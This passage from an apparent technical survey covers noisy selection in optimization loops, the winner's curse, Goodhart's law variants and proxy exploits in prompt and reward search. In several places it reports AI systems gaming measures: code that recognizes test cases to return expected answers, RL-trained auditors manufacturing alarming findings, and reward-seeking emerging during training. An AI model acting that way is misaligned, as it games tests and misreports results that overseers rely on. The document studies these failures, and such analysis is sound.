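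In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers randomly. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement when Shawn tested them on 120 other problems. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes and avoided the loss.

Both experiments favor a strict rule because there was either one very large improvement to find or none. PACE accepts a new candidate only if it wins on at least eight more items than it loses, which is a measured gain of at least 20 points on 40 items and 50 points on 16. When Shawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it was worth 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14. On TREC, where several moderate improvements were available, Hu and Tang's strict significance test lost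 much more.

The type of noise may also explain why Shawn's greedy loops accepted so many changes. When models sample their answers, a lucky incumbent can score lower when the loop scores it again. Hu and Tang stored each instruction's answers, so a lucky incumbent kept its score. Their greedy loops with 16 items accepted only one to three changes per run on average.

### Correcting the reported gain

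A loop can report its progress accurately even if its choices do not improve. The simplest correction shrinks each accepted change's lead over the other proposals, using a reliability estimate from the loop's own scores. In 151 runs with 16 items, Hu and Tang found that shrinkage reduced the average overstatement of gains from 10.8 points to 0.7. But it removed too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks, because it cannot detect an error that all the proposals share.

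An audit set, made up of items that the loop never uses for selection, works better. The researcher scores only the starting and final instructions on it. An audit with 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its proposals. In the same 151 runs, the audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from 15.5 points to 5.7.

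An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take several hundred audit items. Those items must also stay out of later decisions, or they become another selection set.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate correction called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items the search has not used, and repeatedly splits the pool in half. One half sets each candidate's weight, and the other measures the performance of the weighted mixture. Averaging over the splits gives an estimate, and a resampling method gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in choosing among the candidates.

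Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 language models on math and law questions, using two prompt optimizers. When they chose the best candidate on the whole pool and reported its score on that same pool, the result was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. SIREN's result was within 0.2 points of that value.

That comparison exaggerates the winner's curse. At the study's setting, two candidates with accuracies of 35% and 30% get almost equal weights, so the reference is close to the average quality of the shortlist, and some of the winner's lead over that average is real. Another method in the study also split the pool repeatedly, but picked a single winner on one half and scored it on the other. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on the whole pool, and that gap is probably closer to the actual inflation.

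SIREN and the audit set correct the reported score without changing the loop's choices, so they can succeed even though the stricter rules in Hu and Tang's study failed. Of the remedies Hu and Tang tested, only a larger selection set improved both the reported score and the outcome, and it improved the outcome only on TREC.

### Evolved code pipelines and agents

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved pipelines in which one small language model writes code, a program runs it, and another model tries to fix the errors. The search scored 20 pipelines per generation, each on 25 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The problems changed between generations, so luck on particular problems could not build up, but one lucky answer still raised a pipeline's score by four percentage points.

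The winner of one search solved 21 of the 25 problems used to select it, or 84%, but averaged 60% over five runs on all 164 problems. Another winner's score fell from 88% to 57%, although its selection problems were not balanced for difficulty and may have been easy. Small selection sets can evidently inflate scores substantially even without reuse.

McAndrews emphasizes a smaller drop, between scores from a single run on all 164 problems and averages over five runs. The single-run scores were 5% to 7% higher, or three to five percentage points. McAndrews concludes that scoring each pipeline once lets the search select lucky ones. But the score of a language model working alone also fell, from 82 solved problems to an average of 76.6, though no search had selected it. An ordinary single run should be too low as often as too high. All four single-run scores were too high, so someone may have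 picked favorable runs, or the conditions may have changed.

Reuse can also mislead researchers who improve an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control software around its language model). *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies evolved harnesses on the same tasks they used to report the results. The paper compares this approach with simply giving the original harness several attempts at each of 89 tasks carried out in a computer terminal.

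When the methods could use the tasks' own tests to check answers, the original harness solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt and the evolved harness solved 69.7%. Giving the original harness five attempts and keeping any that passed raised its score to 82.0%. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so a gain from repeated attempts can look like a gain from better design. Wang and colleagues also found that the evolved harnesses' advantage carried over poorly to new tasks. On long games with detailed feedback, however, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with the original harness by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another.

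A similar problem arises when models train on their own output. Hu and Tang cite *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of such methods, as evidence that measured gains from self-training can be artifacts of the evaluation.

Some agents improve by writing notes about completed tasks and consulting them later. They don't select changes by their score on a reused set, but luck can still build up because an early success or failure affects the notes and therefore later tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two such methods three times each on web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the results varied more between runs than those of an agent without notes. On one benchmark, the better method gained an average of 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, which had run roughly from easy to hard,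 agents with notes often did worse than the agent without them.

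## What noisy selection implies when the score is a proxy

A coding model that passes a set of automated tests may still write poor software. The tests are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the search selects for in place of what is wanted. With a proxy, even a candidate's true fitness can differ from its usefulness, so a score contains two kinds of error:

measured fitness = usefulness + proxy gap + luck

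The proxy gap is true fitness minus usefulness. It would remain if the search could average away all the luck in training and scoring.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. Researchers now use the name Goodhart's law for many failures of this kind, including the winner's curse.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

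*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can weaken its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's model adds a normally distributed error to the goal, as the Gaussian model of the winner's curse does. When a search picks the highest-scoring of 16 equally good prompts on a small selection set, that error is luck. The error can also come from what the test measures. If a coding test consists mostly of web programming, the top scorers will tend to be better at web programming than at other work, and their scores would overstate their usefulness even without noise.

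Manheim and Garrabrant write that this form is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian estimation can correct for it. Both are right, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimate of how good the winner is, but the search still misses the better candidates that an exact measure would have found.

In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates into a range where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose an architecture search trains each network briefly, because designs that learn quickly usually end up more accurate. Strong selection for early accuracy might lead to tiny networks that learn fastest but soon stop improving. Shrinkage based on ordinary networks would not predict that plateau. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two forms to that between interpolation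 and extrapolation.

The causal form occurs when a change affects something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automated grader may learn to reward length. A mutation that adds "write at length" to a prompt would then raise the score without making the answers more informative.

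The adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals. A model publisher may train models on a leaderboard's questions, knowing that others use its scores to choose models to merge. The candidates themselves can also be this agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its models too weak for adversarial strategies, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that recognizes particular test cases and returns the expected answers.

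### What stronger selection gains

Keeping fewer candidates raises the survivors' scores. How much of the increase is real depends on the tails of the error distribution, which describe how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

Suppose true fitness follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the error is independent of it, and the search keeps every candidate that scores above a cutoff. Integration by parts gives the survivors' average true lead over the population:

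true lead = s² × (density of scores at the cutoff) / (share of candidates above the cutoff)

The ratio is the proportional rate at which the number of remaining candidates falls as the cutoff rises. With normal errors, this rate keeps increasing, and the formula reduces to the breeder's equation. With exponential tails, the rate levels off, and with power-law tails, it eventually falls toward zero.

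The table shows the true lead in points when true fitness and the error each have a standard deviation of one point. The power-law error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Far out in its tail, an error twice as large is about eight times as rare.

| Share of candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
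| 1% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

All three errors have the same standard deviation and do about equally little harm when the search keeps the top tenth. But with power-law tails, the top 0.01% score at least 13 points above average, while their true values are only 0.2 points above it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. With normal errors, it finds that Goodhart's law is only weak.

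Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the true gain can vanish completely. Their theorem applies when true fitness has a finite mean and is independent of the error. The error must be subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it. Extreme true fitness must also be much rarer than extreme error, so that for some p greater than 1, as t grows,

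t^p × P(true fitness > t) / P(error > t) → 0

Under these conditions, raising the cutoff without limit brings the survivors' average true fitness back to the population average. The power-law case in the table meets all of these conditions.

A companion theorem gives the conditions for unlimited gains. True fitness must again be independent of the error and have a finite mean, but it must also have no upper limit. The error's tail must thin out faster than any exponential, so that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors. Neither theorem covers exponential tails, for which the true lead in the table stops at 1.4 points.

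Whether the errors are independent of true fitness matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true fitness. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores, and all the others get exact ones. The highest scores then nearly always belong to middling candidates. They say the survivors' average true fitness approaches zero as the cutoff rises, but it should approach one standard deviation above the mean, because the better candidates in the noisy group still pass a high cutoff more often. The example still supports their conclusion, since average true fitness stops rising however strict the cutoff is.

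Both theorems are about limits, so neither applies literally to accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. They are more relevant to scores with a wide range, such as game points, trading profits or the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models using 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous.

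In earlier experiments, optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered true quality despite the light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the error and true quality were probably not independent. A model trained to produce answers with large errors may learn habits that people dislike.

Limiting the range of a score prevents a single huge value from dominating selection. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can remove information. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. If an extreme score came from luck, scoring the candidate again is a better remedy than clipping.

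### Decline when most changes are slightly harmful

A search can also get steadily worse while reporting nothing but gains. Hu and Tang prove this for a loop in which every proposed change lowers performance by the same small amount. In each round, the loop scores several changes on new items and accepts the best one if it appears to beat the incumbent. Since the candidates have no real differences, luck decides everything, and the expected loss per round is

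loss per round = harm of one change × probability of accepting a change

Suppose each change lowers true accuracy by 0.2 points and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of two points, which is typical of Hu and Tang's prompt loops with 256 items. The loop tries four changes per round, and their errors share half of their variance. It accepts a change in about 77% of rounds, with an average measured gain of about 1.9 points. After 50 rounds, it has accepted about 38 changes with measured gains that add up to roughly 75 points, while true accuracy has fallen by almost 8.

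Trying 16 changes per round would raise the acceptance rate to about 92% and speed up the decline. A larger selection set would slow the decline, but limiting acceptances to one round in 20 would require more than 100,000 items in that set.

Hu and Tang compare this decline to nearly neutral mutations in biology. Natural selection reliably removes a slightly harmful mutation only in a large population. In a small one, chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave can outweigh the mutation's effect, so it may spread to the whole population. By a standard formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% per copy is 81% as likely as a mutation with no effect to take over a population of 1,000, but only 7% as likely in a population of 10,000.

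The size of the selection set corresponds to population size in this comparison, because both determine how small a difference selection can detect. But in biology, luck affects how many offspring an individual actually has, whereas in the loop it affects only the measurement. Adding candidates to a round also makes the loop's problem worse, while adding individuals to a population makes natural selection more effective.

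The decline would probably not continue at a constant rate. An instruction becomes easier to improve as it deteriorates, and a few proposals that help by several points could outweigh many small losses. Lock-in also partly protects loops that reuse their selection set. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs reused theirs and did not confirm a decline.

### Luck fades, but flaws repeat

Re-evaluation can expose a lucky candidate. Whether it can also expose one that exploits a flaw in the measure depends on the following argument:

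1. A candidate's score is the sum of its usefulness, its proxy gap and luck.
2. Re-evaluation draws new luck but measures the same quantity, so averaging several scores reduces the luck and leaves the proxy gap unchanged.
3. Some candidates have a large proxy gap because they exploit a flaw in the measure, and the exploit works every time.
4. The search keeps the candidates with the highest average scores.

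Re-evaluation therefore removes candidates that were merely lucky but keeps those that exploit the measure, and even makes selection for exploits more effective.

Suppose usefulness and the proxy gap each have a standard deviation of one point among 16 candidates, luck has a standard deviation of two points, and the three are independent. If the search scores each candidate once, the winner's score is 4.3 points above the average, of which 0.7 come from usefulness, 0.7 from the proxy gap and 2.9 from luck. If it averages 16 scores per candidate, luck contributes 0.3 points, while usefulness and the proxy gap contribute 1.2 each. Re-evaluation therefore finds a more useful candidate, but that candidate's true fitness also overstates its usefulness by more.

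Averaging more scores per candidate can make the outcome worse when a candidate raises its score in a way that harms performance. Suppose 15 candidates are equally good, and the 16th has a trick that raises its score by three points but makes it five points less useful. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of three points, selection picks the 16th candidate 26% of the time with one score per candidate and 87% of the time with nine. The expected loss of usefulness grows from 1.3 points to 4.3.

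Aging in regularized evolution has the same limitation. An architecture that learns quickly and then stops improving will do well in every short training run, so retraining its descendants doesn't reveal the problem.

Whether the second and third premises hold depends on what the re-evaluation changes. Code that recognizes specific test cases will pass them however often the search reruns them but fail new hidden ones, which makes this trick similar to item luck. A grader's bias toward long answers also affects scores on new questions, so detecting it requires a measure without that bias, such as careful human judgment.

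### A searched reward and a shortcut

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (November 2026), Metoyer encountered both problems while searching for intrinsic rewards, which are extra rewards that encourage a learning agent to explore. The agents moved around small grid worlds, opening doors and picking up objects. Each candidate reward had four "needs", for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, and operating a door or box. The agent earned reward by relieving a need, and 12 numbers set how much each need mattered, how much each event relieved it, and how fast it returned.

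Metoyer compared CMA-ES with random search, giving each method 120 candidates. To score each candidate, Metoyer trained new agents on two tasks, with three seeds per task, and averaged their success rate over the whole of training. Metoyer then re-evaluated the three best candidates from each method on ten new seeds per task.

| Search method | Candidate | Search score | Score on new seeds | Change |
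|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist had scored higher than every random-search finalist. The new seeds reversed that order completely.

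Metoyer is cautious about the cause. The drop in the CMA-ES scores fits a winner's curse, but a winner's curse alone would not make the random-search scores rise. The new seeds may have been easier or harder than the old ones, and different processors added more noise, but Metoyer tested neither explanation.

The Gaussian model predicts a smaller drop for random search, because random search produces candidates that vary more in quality than those of CMA-ES. The size of the CMA-ES drops is also plausible. Judging by the spread in later runs, candidate 113's score from three seeds per task had a standard error of about 0.06. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 30 equally good candidates would score about 0.12 too high.

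A final evaluation with 20 more seeds per task makes the rises look less puzzling. It tested the best re-evaluated candidate from each method. CMA-ES candidate 113 averaged 0.593 on the two search tasks, and random-search candidate 57 averaged 0.581. Both averages are below the search scores, so candidate 57's rise on re-evaluation may have been luck. Metoyer found no significant difference between the two on the search tasks, but the CMA-ES reward did significantly better on a third task that neither search had used.

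The shortcut appeared in a separate test, in which Metoyer added an action that instantly set all the needs to zero. An agent could then collect the reward for relieving them without opening a door or picking anything up. New agents trained with candidate 113's reward had an average success rate of 0.829 without this action and 0.136 with it. That was lower than the 0.286 for agents with no intrinsic reward, though those agents trained with different seeds.

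Testing candidate 113 on more seeds could not have revealed this weakness, because the reset action did not exist in the search's environments. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a relationship between score and goal fails under new conditions. The result does not show that the search favored rewards with this weakness, and Metoyer had seen the same failure in an earlier study with a hand-designed reward. The search gave no protection against the weakness because it could select only against failures that occurred in its environments.

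### Varied tests, noise and the supply of exploits

Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the environments and selecting on tasks with different structures. More generally, varied measures may expose an exploit that repeating one measure would miss. For example, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models as auditors that investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded each investigation with a single score. In both versions of the score they tried, the auditors learned to cheat, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions they had not established.

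A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no problem to find, because otherwise the auditors raised too many false alarms. An auditor that always reports a problem scores well if every model has one, and more runs on the same kind of model would not reveal the flaw.

Varied measures help less if they share a flaw. Suppose a candidate's proxy gap under each grader has a standard deviation of one point, and any two graders' gaps have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four graders reduces the variance of the gap from 1 to 0.625, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 0.5. If all the graders prefer long answers, their agreement is not evidence that long answers are better.

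Training in varied environments can remove narrow exploits but also favor broader ones. Suppose a trick earns five points in one environment and nothing elsewhere, while a general strategy earns one point in every environment by working out how points are awarded and doing whatever earns them. In a search that uses only the first environment, the trick wins by four points. Averaged over ten environments including the first, the trick earns 0.5 points and the general strategy earns one, so the search favors pursuing the score itself.

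Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It develops a mathematical framework for measuring training pressures, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, training on sufficiently diverse tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

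The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to please its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and saw no such effect. Good results across many environments cannot rule out exploitation if the same strategy of pursuing the score works in all of them. But a strategy that works everywhere may also be real skill, so this is not an argument against varied training.

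Noise offers some protection because it hides small exploits. In the example with 16 candidates, if the trick were worth 0.3 points instead of three, the candidate using it would win about 7% of the time with one score per candidate and 10% with nine scores each, compared with 6% if the trick had no effect. But noise hides a real improvement of 0.3 points just as well. Leaving scores noisy is therefore useful only if exploits tend to bring smaller gains than real improvements, and a serious flaw in the measure often allows exploits with large gains.

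Finally, selection can act only on existing variation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes language-model training with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In this equation, selection changes a trait's average in proportion to the covariance between the trait and fitness. If no candidate has the trait, the covariance is zero and selection cannot make the trait more common, however much the trait would raise the score.

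A small search is less likely than a large one to find a rare exploit. If one candidate in 10,000 contains a particular exploit by chance, a search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of finding it, and a search through 20,000 has an 86% chance. Selection can then spread the exploit quickly. In a large population where 1% of candidates have it and all of them rank in the top tenth, keeping only the top tenth raises their share to 10% in one round. If their copies keep the exploit and outscore everyone else, a second round raises it to 100%.
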